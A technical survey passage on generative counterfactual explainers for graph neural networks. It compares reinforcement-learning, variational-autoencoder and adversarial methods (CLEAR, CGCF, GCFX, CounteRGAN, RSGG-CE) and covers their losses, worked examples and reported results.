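An agent's greatest practical advantage is that a rule can remove an edit before the agent can choose it. *GCFX* (2026) shows what can happen without such a rule, using molecules from GCFExplainer, which explores random edits. These molecules include a fluorine atom with four bonds and a carbon atom with six. MEG's filter prevents such results without a reward penalty that needs tuning.

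However, a filter enforces only the rules someone has written down. MACDA's edits obey the valence rules but lowered the average drug-likeness. Nguyen and colleagues raised it again by adding drug-likeness to the reward, but the joint effect became smaller. In graphs without strict rules, such as social networks, a filter has much less to check edits against.

InduCE needs access only to the classifier's predictions, but training requires many of them. With 100 training nodes, 500 passes through them and up to 15 edits per node in each pass, InduCE may call the classifier 750,000 times. These calls take about 12 minutes at a thousandth of a second each. If the classifier is a remote service that takes a tenth of a second per call, they take 21 hours, and the owner may charge for every call.

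These drawbacks may help explain why later work has mostly used other methods. *MPGE* (October 2026) still cited MEG as its example of reinforcement learning for molecules, but its own method only searches for fragments to delete. Recent direct comparisons rarely include agents like MEG's.

One later method keeps the reward but no longer edits atoms and bonds directly. RLHEX, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Global Human-guided Counterfactual Explanations for Molecular Properties via Reinforcement Learning*, looks for a small set of molecules that serve as counterfactuals for a whole dataset. The agent's action is to shift the 56 numbers with which a variational autoencoder represents an input molecule, and the decoder then builds a new molecule from them out of common chemical fragments. The reward for a molecule $C$ is

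$$\mathbb{1}[C\text{ is valid}]\cdot\big(p(C)+10\,\text{cov}(C)\big),$$

where $p(C)$ is the probability of the desired label and $\text{cov}(C)$ is the share of input molecules within a set distance of $C$. An invalid molecule earns nothing, however well it does otherwise.

On the AIDS dataset, ten molecules from RLHEX covered 82 per cent of the inputs. Simulated annealing, which used the same autoencoder and reward but no learned policy, covered 76 per cent. On Mutagenicity the gain was only 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the variation between runs. The definition of coverage is also generous, because it allows a distance of up to 0.87 on a scale based on Tanimoto similarity. If distance means one minus similarity, a molecule can count as covered with a similarity of just 0.13. Such a counterfactual may show what the desired class looks like, but a chemist cannot use it to identify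 a small change that would flip a particular molecule's label.

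## How does a variational autoencoder produce counterfactual graphs?

Wang and colleagues' agent shifts the 56 numbers that make up the latent code of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder network that computes a code from a graph and a decoder network that turns a code back into a graph. Training gives similar graphs nearby codes. A method can then search for a counterfactual by moving from one code to another, or train the decoder to output one directly.

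### Encoder, decoder and the training bound

For each latent number, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the VAE draws the number as $z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Because all the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, gradient descent can still adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

Most graph decoders follow GraphVAE, which Simonovsky and Komodakis introduced in 2018. The version in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) outputs a "probabilistic graph" on $k$ nodes, where $k$ is the largest number allowed. This graph contains a probability for every possible edge and for each atom type and bond type.

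Training should make the real graphs probable, but computing $\ln p(G)$ exactly would mean averaging over every possible code. The encoder's distribution $q(z\mid G)$ provides a lower bound instead:

$$\ln p(G)=\ln\int q(z\mid G)\,\frac{p(G\mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z\mid G)}\,dz\ \ \ge\ \ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(G\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid G)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The first term on the right is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder rebuilds the input from its code. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution. For a single latent number it equals

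$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big),$$

which is 0 when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and 0.82 when $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$.

With the reconstruction term alone, the encoder could give every graph its own tiny region of the latent space, and the decoder would produce meaningless graphs for the codes in between. The KL term makes the regions overlap, so neighbouring codes decode to similar graphs. But if the KL term has too much weight, the encoder gives every graph the same distribution, and the codes carry no information about the graphs.

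### CLEAR: training the decoder to change the label

*CLEAR*, by Ma, Guo and colleagues, trains a VAE that outputs a counterfactual instead of a copy of the input. The encoder reads the graph and the desired label $y^*$, and the decoder reads the code and $y^*$. The bound becomes

$$\ln P(G'\mid y^*,G)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln P(G'\mid z,y^*,G)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z\mid G,y^*)\,\|\,P(z\mid G,y^*)\big).$$

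The reconstruction term now requires correct counterfactuals to compare with, and no dataset contains them. Ma and colleagues replace it with two properties that a counterfactual should have, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[d_A(A,\hat A')+\beta\,d_X(X,X')+\alpha\,\ell(f(G'),y^*)\big]+\mathrm{KL}.$$

- $d_A$ is the cross-entropy between the input's adjacency matrix and the decoded edge probabilities $\hat A'$.
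- $d_X$ is the distance between the old and new node features, with a weight $\beta$ of 10.
- $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the desired label, with a weight $\alpha$ of 5.
- The KL term keeps the encoder's distribution near a prior whose mean and variance come from small networks that read $y^*$, so each desired label can have its own region of the latent space.

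CLEAR's encoder compresses the whole graph into 32 numbers. The decoder outputs features and edge probabilities, and CLEAR includes each edge at random with its given probability. Sampling several sets of 32 numbers for one input gives several counterfactuals.

With this replacement, the model is no longer trained to produce realistic graphs. Chen, Amara and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network*, point out that a standard graph VAE aims at realistic graphs, whereas a VAE-based explainer maximises the likelihood of a valid explanation. No term in CLEAR's loss compares the output with real graphs of the desired class. Bechtoldt and Bender count CLEAR among the methods that use a generative model to stay close to the data, but Ma and colleagues themselves leave this to future work. Adversarial generators and diffusion models restore the aim of realism in different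 ways.

Training CLEAR by gradient descent on $\ell$ requires gradients through the classifier $f$, although Ma and colleagues also describe the method as needing only the classifier's predictions. Training it on a remote classifier that returns only labels would therefore require a differentiable substitute for that classifier. Once trained, the generator no longer needs gradients.

### Matching the nodes

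CLEAR's decoder builds a new graph, so its nodes must be matched to the input's before $d_A$ is meaningful. For example, a path of three nodes has edges 1–2 and 2–3 if the middle node is number 2, but 1–2 and 1–3 if the middle node is number 1. The two adjacency matrices differ on two of the three node pairs, although the graphs have the same structure.

CLEAR therefore finds a matching matrix $M$, in which $M_{ij}=1$ if node $i$ of the output corresponds to node $j$ of the input. The product $MAM^{\top}$ is the input's adjacency matrix with its nodes renumbered to match the output, and CLEAR measures the distance between this matrix and the decoded one. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* instead numbers each molecule's atoms by a fixed rule, called a canonical order, because this is faster than matching.

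### From edge probabilities to a graph

Suppose the input is a path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, and every real graph in the desired class is a triangle with one extra node attached. Adding the edge 1–3 would be enough. The decoder is fairly sure about the triangle, and it has learned that node 4 hangs from one of the other three, but not from which one:

$$\hat A'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.90&0.90&0.25\\0.90&0&0.90&0.30\\0.90&0.90&0&0.45\\0.25&0.30&0.45&0\end{pmatrix}$$

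The probabilities in the last row add up to 1, as they should if node 4 has exactly one neighbour. But none of them reaches 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves node 4 isolated. The resulting graph, a triangle plus the isolated node, resembles neither the input nor any real graph in the class. It still counts as a successful counterfactual if the classifier's prediction depends only on whether the graph contains a triangle.

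Drawing the edges at random does not solve the problem, because each edge is drawn independently of the others. Node 4 gets no edge in 29 per cent of the sampled graphs, exactly one in 46 per cent and two or more in 26 per cent. The triangle is complete in 73 per cent. Only about a third of the sampled graphs therefore belong to the desired class.

CLEAR's distance term encourages this kind of uncertainty. The input lacks the edge 1–3, so a probability of 0.9 for that edge adds 2.30 to $d_A$, while a probability of 0.6 adds only 0.92 and still passes the threshold.

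*GCFX*, which used CLEAR as a baseline, reports the same fault on real data, where CLEAR tended to produce sparse graphs, some of them disconnected. A repair step that connects the pieces can help. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* assumes that molecules are connected when it decodes a graph. In the example, attaching node 4 by its most probable edge, 3–4, gives the one-edit counterfactual.

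### How CLEAR performed

Ma and colleagues tested CLEAR on three datasets, all with artificial labels. Each graph in Community consists of two random groups of ten nodes, and its label depends on how densely connected the first group is. Ogbg-molhiv contains 31,957 molecules. Each molecule's label depends on the average of a made-up feature that Ma and colleagues attached to every atom, not on anything related to HIV. IMDB-M contains 1,160 networks of actors who appeared in the same films.

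The baselines included random edits, CF-GNNExplainer and a version of MEG without its chemical rules, each with up to 150 steps. The comparison used only 20 test graphs per dataset because several baselines are slow. In the table, edge similarity is the share of adjacency entries that stay the same, and the last column shows how often the edits satisfied a causal relation described below.

| Dataset | Method | Validity | Edge similarity | Causal relation respected |
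|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Random edits | 53% | 77% | 52% |
| Community | CF-GNNExplainer | 90% | 72% | 14% |
| Community | MEG | 88% | 71% | 10% |
| Community | CLEAR | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Ogbg-molhiv | Random edits | 48% | 87% | 46% |
| Ogbg-molhiv | CF-GNNExplainer | 54% | 92% | 49% |
| Ogbg-molhiv | MEG | 49% | 93% | 50% |
| Ogbg-molhiv | CLEAR | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| IMDB-M | Random edits | 50% | 67% | 43% |
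| IMDB-M | CF-GNNExplainer | 95% | 74% | 51% |
| IMDB-M | MEG | 90% | 72% | 51% |
| IMDB-M | CLEAR | 96% | 75% | 73% |

CLEAR has its largest lead in validity on Ogbg-molhiv, where the label depends on a node feature. This lead follows almost directly from the set-up, because CLEAR can change node features while the baselines edit only the graph's structure. On the other two datasets, CLEAR leads CF-GNNExplainer by four points and one point, which are small differences on 20 graphs.

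The edge similarities are also less impressive than they seem. A Community graph has 190 pairs of nodes and 45 edges on average, so deleting every edge would still give a similarity of 76 per cent. CLEAR's 77 per cent corresponds to about 44 changed pairs, nearly as many as the graph has edges. By comparison, moving the first group's density just across the classifier's boundary should take about 11 edits on average.

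Speed is the clearest advantage. After training, CLEAR took 0.01 seconds per counterfactual, against 22 to 28 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer and MEG.

### Edits that respect causes

CLEAR's second aim is to make edits that respect how a graph's properties cause one another. Ma and colleagues give the example of a research team whose grant application a classifier rejects. More collaboration between its members would change the prediction, but it would also improve the team's culture. A counterfactual that adds collaborations without changing the culture therefore describes a team that would not exist.

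A structural causal model makes this precise. It computes each variable from its causes and from an exogenous variable, which stands for everything outside the model. To find out what would have happened under a change, one keeps the exogenous variables fixed, makes the change and recomputes whatever depends on it. In Community, the edge probabilities in the two groups are linked by

$$p_2=-0.15\,p_1+U_2,$$

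cut off at 0 and 1. Take a graph with $p_1=0.2$ and $U_2=0.5$, which gives $p_2=0.47$. Raising $p_1$ to 0.6 should lower $p_2$ to 0.41. With 45 possible edges in each group, the first group gains about 18 edges and the second should lose about three.

$U_2$ is a hidden cause, and many different causal models can produce the same data. CLEAR therefore adds an auxiliary variable $S$, which is observed for every graph and fed to the encoder. In the Community dataset, $S$ is an integer from 0 to 9, and each value confines $U_2$ to a band 0.085 wide, a tenth of its 0.85 range across the whole dataset.

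The idea comes from nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent hidden sources from a mixture of them. It assumes that a smooth, invertible function turns the sources into the data. Ma and colleagues also assume that the latent numbers are independent of one another once $S$ is known:

$$P(z\mid S)=\prod_j P(z_j\mid S).$$

Both assumptions are hard to defend for real graphs. A function that outputs discrete edges is not smooth, and nobody can check whether unobserved causes are independent. The paper's theorem only derives the training bound with $S$ included, and does not prove that the learned codes match the true causes.

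Ma and colleagues object to earlier methods because they require a diagram of the causal relations, which is often unavailable. CLEAR doesn't need this diagram, but the user must supply an informative $S$. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues generated $S$ together with the data. They suggest a time index or a class label as real examples, but a chemist with a set of molecules may have no variable that carries information about the hidden causes.

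The test was lenient, since it checked only whether the second variable moved in the right direction. Random edits passed it about half the time, and CLEAR passed it 64 to 73 per cent of the time. Removing $S$ lowered the score, so $S$ contributed to the result.

Whether causal edits are desirable depends on what the counterfactual is for. A team leader who wants advice needs to know that the culture would change too. For someone who wants to understand the classifier, a change in culture that doesn't affect the prediction only makes the explanation longer.

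### Why smooth codes fit strict rules poorly

Small movements through a latent space change the decoded probabilities gradually, but a molecule either satisfies the rules of chemistry or breaks them. A neutral nitrogen atom has a valence of three, and a double bond counts as two. Suppose one molecule has a nitrogen with a double bond to atom a and a single bond to atom b, and another molecule has them the other way round. Along the line between their codes, the probability of a double bond to a falls while the probability of a double bond to b rises. Unless both cross 0.5 at the same point, the decoder will, for part of the line, make both bonds double, which breaks the valence rule, or both single, which leaves room for an extra hydrogen and so gives a third molecule. If the bonds are instead sampled independently, then at a midpoint where both probabilities are 0.5, only half the samples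 have exactly one double bond.

CLEAR cannot even represent this example, because its decoder outputs edges without bond types. Hansen, Pegios and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Counterfactual Explainable AI via Latent Space Traversal*, present CGCF, whose decoder does output them. It builds the graph in four stages, each of which depends on the ones before:

$$p(G\mid z)=p(B\mid z)\;p(V\mid z,B)\;p(A\mid z,B,V)\;p(E\mid z,B,V,A).$$

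The decoder first predicts which nodes exist ($B$), then their types ($V$), then which pairs share an edge ($A$), and finally the type of each edge ($E$). This order prevents an edge from ending at a missing atom and a bond type from appearing where there is no bond. But none of the four stages adds up the bonds at each atom, so the nitrogen can still end up with two double bonds.

CGCF's VAE never sees a counterfactual loss. It trains only to reconstruct graphs, with a reduced weight on the KL term, and the search for a counterfactual comes afterwards:

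1. Encode the input graph as $z_0$.
2. Decode the current code and run the classifier on the result.
3. If the classifier gives the desired label, stop moving and return the decoded graph.
4. Otherwise, take a step $z_{i+1}=z_i-\epsilon\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,y^*)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss for the desired label, and return to step 2.

The autoencoder is therefore trained once and reused, while the search is a separate optimisation for each input and needs the classifier's gradients. The search has no distance term either, so to keep the counterfactual close to the input, it relies on starting at the input's code and stopping as soon as the label changes. If the decoder reconstructs the input imperfectly, its errors count as edits, and a large enough error could change the label before the search takes a step.

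The network is permutation equivariant, meaning that renumbering the input's nodes renumbers the output's nodes in the same way. This keeps the input and the counterfactual aligned, so CGCF does not need CLEAR's matching step.

Gradient steps can also lead to codes that the decoder has never learned to handle. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that optimising a code can push it outside the prior. Under a standard normal prior, a latent value of 4 is about 3,000 times less likely than one of 0, so the decoder is trained on almost no such values. CGCF's search has no KL term to keep the code near the prior.

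Bechtoldt and Bender raise a more basic objection to both CLEAR and CGCF. They doubt that a continuous latent space is a good model for graphs, which are discrete and tightly constrained. The same objection would apply to the autoencoder in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Large Language Models* (2024). Its encoder takes a written instruction for changing the molecule as input, but its decoder still turns a continuous code into edges, atom attributes and bond attributes.

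*Conditional Constrained Graph Variational Autoencoders for Molecule Design* (2020) describes an alternative decoder, developed by Liu and colleagues, that adds bonds one at a time and removes any atoms left isolated at the end. Such a decoder can check an atom's free valence before adding each bond. However, every discrete choice would interrupt the gradient that CGCF follows through its decoder.

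### GCFX: a few counterfactuals for a whole dataset

An amortised generator can produce a counterfactual for each of several thousand molecules, but that is too many for a person to read to learn how the classifier behaves in general. Guo and colleagues define the task of explaining this general behaviour as finding one rule per class that turns any graph outside the class into one the classifier assigns to it. In practice, GCFExplainer and GCFX return a small set of counterfactual graphs, and the rule amounts to replacing each input with the nearest graph in the set.

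The measure of success is coverage, which RLHEX's reward applies to one molecule at a time. A set $\Omega$ covers an input in the dataset $D$ if at least one of its graphs is within a distance $\delta$:

$$\text{coverage}_\delta(\Omega)=\frac{\big|\{G\in D:\ \min_{G'\in\Omega}\text{dist}(G,G')\le\delta\}\big|}{|D|}.$$

The distance is the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into the other (the graph edit distance), scaled by graph size. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so *GCFX*, by Hu and Liu, estimates it with a neural network.

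GCFX generates its candidates with a vector-quantised autoencoder. It has two encoders, one that takes the graph with its own label and one that takes the same graph with the desired label. Each outputs a vector for every node, which keeps details that a summary of the whole graph would lose. GCFX then replaces each vector with the nearest of 1,024 vectors in a learned codebook. For example, if the codebook were $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, a node with the vector $(0.8,0.3)$ would get $(1,0)$. During training, the codebook entries come to represent common local structures.

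The replacement step has no useful gradient, so GCFX uses the straight-through estimator, as XPlore does. Its model has no KL term and no distribution over codes, so it is no longer strictly variational.

The decoder also differs from CLEAR's. It starts with random values for all possible edges and refines nodes and edges in turn over four rounds, so each edge can take account of what is happening around it. Its output includes edge types, with "no edge" as one of them. The loss has three parts:

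- A proximity term asks the first encoder's codes to rebuild the input and the second encoder's codes to produce a graph close to it, with some slack for the necessary edits.
- A prediction term asks the classifier to give the second graph the desired label.
- A codebook term pulls the node vectors and the codebook entries towards each other.

To choose the final set, GCFX first ranks the candidates by a score that combines validity, coverage and how typical their codebook entries are of counterfactuals. It takes the top candidate, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered. If the first choice covers inputs 1 to 4, GCFX prefers a candidate covering 5 and 6 to one covering 3, 4 and 5.

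GCFExplainer selects its set in a similar way but finds candidates by a random walk. Each step of the walk is one edit, and the walk tends to return to graphs it has already visited. Hu and Liu compared the two methods, along with CLEAR+, which applies GCFExplainer's selection to CLEAR's output. P5Motif is their synthetic dataset, in which six small patterns define one of the classes. Each method returned 20 graphs for P5Motif and 50 for each molecular dataset. The cost is the typical distance from an input to the nearest graph in the set.

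| Dataset | GCFExplainer: coverage, cost | CLEAR+: coverage, cost | GCFX: coverage, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5Motif | 33.2%, 0.13 | 20.4%, 0.23 | 41.3%, 0.11 |
| Mutagenicity | 53.3%, 0.15 | 23.7%, 0.25 | 59.8%, 0.19 |
| AIDS | 27.3%, 0.17 | 11.4%, 0.28 | 31.9%, 0.21 |
| BBBP | 28.8%, 0.16 | 13.8%, 0.26 | 29.9%, 0.18 |

GCFX has the highest coverage on every dataset, but its lead on BBBP is only one point, and the paper does not report the variation between runs. Its cost is higher than GCFExplainer's on all three molecular datasets. GCFExplainer's random walk can also find smaller edits when the problem is easy. On one P5Motif graph that needed only one edit, GCFExplainer's counterfactual had a cost of 0.04 and GCFX's had 0.07. On a more complicated graph, GCFExplainer's cost was 0.12 and GCFX's was 0.08.

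For each counterfactual, Hu and Liu divide the probability of the desired label by that of the most probable other label, and cap the result at 1.5. The average of these results is the validity score, which is difficult to interpret because it doesn't show what share of the counterfactuals flip the label. GCFX's score of 1.15 on AIDS could mean that every counterfactual flips the label narrowly, or that about a quarter fail completely and the rest reach the cap.

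In the molecules Hu and Liu show, the counterfactuals from GCFX obey the valence rules, unlike those from GCFExplainer and CLEAR. Hu and Liu do not count how often GCFX's counterfactuals obey these rules over a whole dataset, and nothing in the decoder guarantees that they will.

As with RLHEX, a set that covers many inputs gives less information about each one. Bechtoldt and Bender criticize explanations that apply a few substitution rules to a whole dataset for trading faithfulness to individual graphs for coverage. The costs in the table show how much faithfulness GCFX loses. An average Mutagenicity molecule has about 61 atoms and bonds in total, so a cost of 0.19 means roughly 12 edits if the distance is scaled by the size of one graph, and twice as many if it is scaled by the size of both.

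## How does an adversarial generator produce counterfactual graphs?

CLEAR is trained without comparing the graphs it generates with real graphs of the desired class. A generative adversarial network (GAN) makes this comparison by training two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real.

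### The contest between two networks

In the standard form, the generator $g$ turns random noise $z$ into an example, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an example is real. Training looks for

$$\min_g\max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1-D(g(z))\big)\big].$$

The discriminator raises this value by rating real examples near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator can influence only the second term, which falls as the ratings of its examples rise. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

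$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

If a certain graph makes up 3 per cent of the real data and 1 per cent of the generator's output, its rating is 0.75, so the generator gains by producing it more often. Training reaches equilibrium when the two distributions match and every rating is 0.5.

This adversarial training uses neither a particular input nor the classifier. A simple way to fix this is to replace the noise with the input and add a loss term for the desired label. But the generator may then ignore the input and return the same convincing counterfactual for every molecule, however different it is from the original. This failure is called mode collapse.

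### CounteRGAN: generating only the change

Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2021), in *CounteRGAN*, have the generator output a change to the input, called a residual. The discriminator and the classifier both receive the sum $x+g(x)$. If the classifier's gradients are available, the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)+\log\big(1-D(x+g(x))\big)+\log\big(1-p_t(x+g(x))\big)+\alpha\|g(x)\|_1+\beta\|g(x)\|_2^2\big],$$

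where $p_t$ is the classifier's probability for the target label $t$. With the discriminator alone, the best residual would be zero, because the input is already a real example. The term with $p_t$ pushes the sum towards the target label, and the last two terms keep the change small.

The residual form makes mode collapse harder. A standard generator can collapse simply by learning a constant output. If a residual generator outputs a constant, it shifts all inputs by the same amount, so they stay as different from one another as before. To map every input $x$ to the same result $c$, it would have to output $c-x$ for each one, and the size terms penalise such large changes.

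Nemirovsky and colleagues tested the method by having it turn 10,000 images of handwritten digits into 4s. In their examples, the standard GAN drew the same 4 whatever the input. The table compares both methods with a gradient search that starts afresh for each image. The realism error is an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the counterfactual, which averages 3.89 for real test images.

| | Gradient search | Standard GAN | CounteRGAN |
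|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability of "4" | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Total change to the pixels | 20.6 | 152.0 | 79.5 |
| Realism error | 4.56 | 4.50 | 3.95 |
| Time per image | 4.1 s | 0.013 s | 0.013 s |

CounteRGAN changed the images about half as much as the standard GAN, and its results looked more like real digits. But on COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 arrests used to predict reoffending, CounteRGAN raised the probability of the target label by only 0.07 on average, compared with 0.29 for the standard GAN and 0.38 for the gradient search.

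A second version works without the classifier's gradients. It drops the term with $p_t$ and instead weights each real example by $p_t(x)$ when training the discriminator. An example with a target probability of 0.9 then counts nine times as much as one with 0.1, so examples likely to have the target label have more influence on what the discriminator learns to classify as real. Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that the generator's output converges to a distribution proportional to $p_t(x)\,p_{\text{real}}(x)$. The proof leaves out the size terms and applies only to the overall distribution of outputs. It does not guarantee that any particular input changes its label, since examples with a target probability of 0.3 still have some weight.

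### G-CounteRGAN: the graph as a picture

Residuals suit graphs well because a residual of zero copies the input. The output also keeps the input's node numbering, so the method does not need the matching step that CLEAR requires. G-CounteRGAN, the first adaptation to graphs, treats the adjacency matrix as a black-and-white image with one pixel per pair of nodes. Its networks use image convolutions, which combine each pixel with those around it.

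Entries are next to each other in an adjacency matrix only because of how the nodes are numbered, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph show neighbouring parts of a scene. A three-by-three window centred on the pair (5, 9) covers the pairs between nodes 4 to 6 and nodes 8 to 10, and these nodes may lie in unrelated parts of the graph.

*Are Generative-Based Graph Counterfactual Explainers Worth It?* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo, 2025) compares G-CounteRGAN with other generative methods and with search and heuristic methods. It stresses that generative methods, unlike heuristic ones, can produce many counterfactuals for one input by sampling a learned latent space. But a random heuristic can also return different counterfactuals if it runs several times, so the advantage depends on whether the learned samples are better.

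G-CounteRGAN produced poor counterfactuals, which differed from the input graphs almost as much as random graphs would. *Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo, 2023) tested it on two datasets. Its version of Tree-Cycles has 500 graphs with 28 nodes each, about half of them trees and the rest with up to three cycles. The brain-scan dataset has one graph of 116 regions for each of 101 children, 49 of them with autism. If a coin toss decided whether to connect each pair of nodes, the resulting graph would differ from the input in an average of 189 pairs on Tree-Cycles and 3,335 on the brain scans. G-CounteRGAN's graphs differed in 182 and 3,184.

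G-CounteRGAN changed the label of 50.4 per cent of the Tree-Cycles graphs, which is exactly the share of trees in the dataset. We would expect this from a method that adds edges everywhere, because a dense graph always contains a cycle. Each explanation took 633 seconds, and a single step of the search for good settings took several days. On this evidence, G-CounteRGAN was not worth the computing time.

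### RSGG-CE: a generator that reads the graph

The same paper introduces RSGG-CE, the Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations, which replaces the image networks with graph networks. Its generator is a graph autoencoder. A GCN encoder gives each node a vector $z_i$, and the decoder computes a residual for every pair of nodes from the inner product of their vectors:

$$\hat A_{ij}=\tanh\big(z_i^{\top}z_j\big).$$

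The hyperbolic tangent keeps each residual between −1 and 1, so adding $\hat A$ to $A$ can weaken an existing edge or introduce a missing one. A residual of −0.4 on an existing edge gives 0.6, and a residual of 0.1 on a missing edge gives 0.1. RSGG-CE uses these sums as edge probabilities. Like CGCF's network, this generator is permutation equivariant, so the node numbering no longer matters.

With two classes, RSGG-CE trains a separate generator for each direction of change between them. To explain why graphs have label $c$, the generator receives only graphs that the classifier labels $c$, and the discriminator receives graphs with other labels as its real examples. If the inputs are cyclic graphs, for example, the real examples are trees. Unlike an unchanged input in CounteRGAN, an unchanged cyclic graph therefore does not resemble the discriminator's real examples.

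If $\mathcal G_c$ is the set of training graphs with label $c$, $\mathcal G_{\neg c}$ is the set of all others, and $G'$ is the generator's version of $G$, the training objective is

$$\sum_{G\in\mathcal G_{\neg c}}\log D(G)+\sum_{G\in\mathcal G_c}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(G')\neq c]\,\log D(G')+\log\big(1-D(G')\big)\Big).$$

Because of the indicator, a generated graph that changes the label counts as a real example as well as a generated one. If the discriminator maximises the whole sum, its best rating for a generated graph unlike any in the data is 0.5 if the label changes and 0 if it does not. The generator is trained to get high ratings, so it moves towards graphs that change the label. RSGG-CE needs only the classifier's labels for this, not its gradients.

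The objective has no term for the size of the change to the input graph. Prado-Romero and colleagues still expect the counterfactuals to stay close to the input, but suggest adding such a term in future work.

### Sampling edges in two groups

After training, the generator runs once on a new graph and the method builds a counterfactual from the resulting probabilities:

1. Start with all the nodes and no edges.
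2. Draw each edge of the input with its probability, without running the classifier.
3. Go through the pairs that have no edge in the input. Draw each one with its probability, and run the classifier after every draw.
4. Return the graph as soon as the label changes. If it never does, return the input unchanged, which counts as a failure.

Prado-Romero and colleagues call this partial-order sampling because the method tries existing edges before missing ones but sets no order within either group. The probabilities therefore affect whether an edge enters the graph, but not when the method tries it. Users can choose a different order to suit their application.

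For example, a graph might consist of a triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3 with a tail, 3–4–5, where all nodes have the same features. The classifier labels a graph "cyclic" if it contains a cycle and "tree" otherwise. The residuals below are invented, and the probabilities are the sums cut off at 0 and 1.

| Pair | In the input? | Residual | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Yes | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1–3 | Yes | −0.40 | 0.60 |
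| 2–3 | Yes | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3–4 | Yes | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 4–5 | Yes | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3–5 | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1–4, 1–5, 2–4, 2–5 | No | Negative | 0.00 |

Nodes 1 and 2 have the same surroundings, so the encoder gives them the same vector. The inner product of a vector with itself cannot be negative, so the generator cannot weaken the edge between them. For the same reason, it could not break a plain ring of identical nodes. Here the tail makes node 3 different, which allows negative residuals on edges 1–3 and 2–3.

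For each edge, the method picks a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the edge if the number is below its probability. Edges 1–2 and 4–5 always stay. A draw of 0.35 keeps 1–3, 0.82 removes 2–3, and 0.50 keeps 3–4, which leaves the path 2–1–3–4–5. The next pair, 1–4, has a probability of 0, so no edge is added. The classifier then runs for the first time and returns "tree", so the method stops with a counterfactual one edit from the input.

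A single pass can fail. It keeps both 1–3 and 2–3 with a probability of $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, and the cycle then remains, because adding edges cannot break it. It removes both with a probability of 0.16, which splits the graph in two by separating nodes 1 and 2 from the rest, but this classifier still labels the result "tree". The probability of a connected tree after one edit is $0.48\times0.95$, or about 46 per cent.

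The classifier's check also uses the decoder's reconstructed node features instead of the original ones. If the classifier relies on node features, a reconstruction error could change the label regardless of the edges.

### Results on trees and brain scans

Prado-Romero and colleagues compared RSGG-CE with four learned methods by tenfold cross-validation, which tests each graph on a model trained without it. They tuned the settings on Tree-Cycles to maximize validity. Each table cell lists the validity, the average number of edits and the time per graph.

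| Method | Tree-Cycles | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| MEG | 53.0%, 160, 272 s | Did not converge |
| CF² | 49.6%, 28, 4.8 s | 46.3%, 656, 15 s |
| CLEAR | 50.4%, 62, 25 s | 55.4%, 1,479, 276 s |
| G-CounteRGAN | 50.4%, 182, 633 s | 52.9%, 3,184, 969 s |
| RSGG-CE | 88.5%, 11, 0.08 s | 60.3%, 235, 80 s |

On Tree-Cycles, a method must delete edges from cyclic graphs and add edges to trees. CF² can only delete edges, and its validity equals the share of cyclic graphs. The validity of both CLEAR and G-CounteRGAN equals the share of trees. RSGG-CE evidently works in both directions, because its validity is far above the share of either class. Its 11 edits are still more than necessary, since adding one edge to a tree creates a cycle and deleting three edges can break three separate cycles.

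The brain-scan result is much weaker. RSGG-CE's lead over CLEAR is about five children, and its average counterfactual changes the equivalent of a third of the graph's 656 edges. Prado-Romero and colleagues show two examples in which RSGG-CE only deleted edges, and they conclude that this dataset mainly requires deletions. But the method samples existing edges before trying additions, so it would favour deletions even if a few additions could also change the label.

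### How much does the generator contribute?

The paper's four ablation studies vary the Tree-Cycles data, whereas ablations usually remove parts of a method to measure what each contributes. None of the four removes the generator or the classifier checks, so they give only indirect evidence of what either contributes.

With four cycles in graphs of 128 nodes, validity rose to 100 per cent as the cycles grew from 3 nodes towards 28. Prado-Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator learns larger cycles more easily, but also note that a larger cycle has more edges where it can be cut. Random edge deletion would produce the same trend. If every edge had a 10 per cent chance of disappearing, a 3-node cycle would break 27 per cent of the time and a 28-node cycle 95 per cent of the time.

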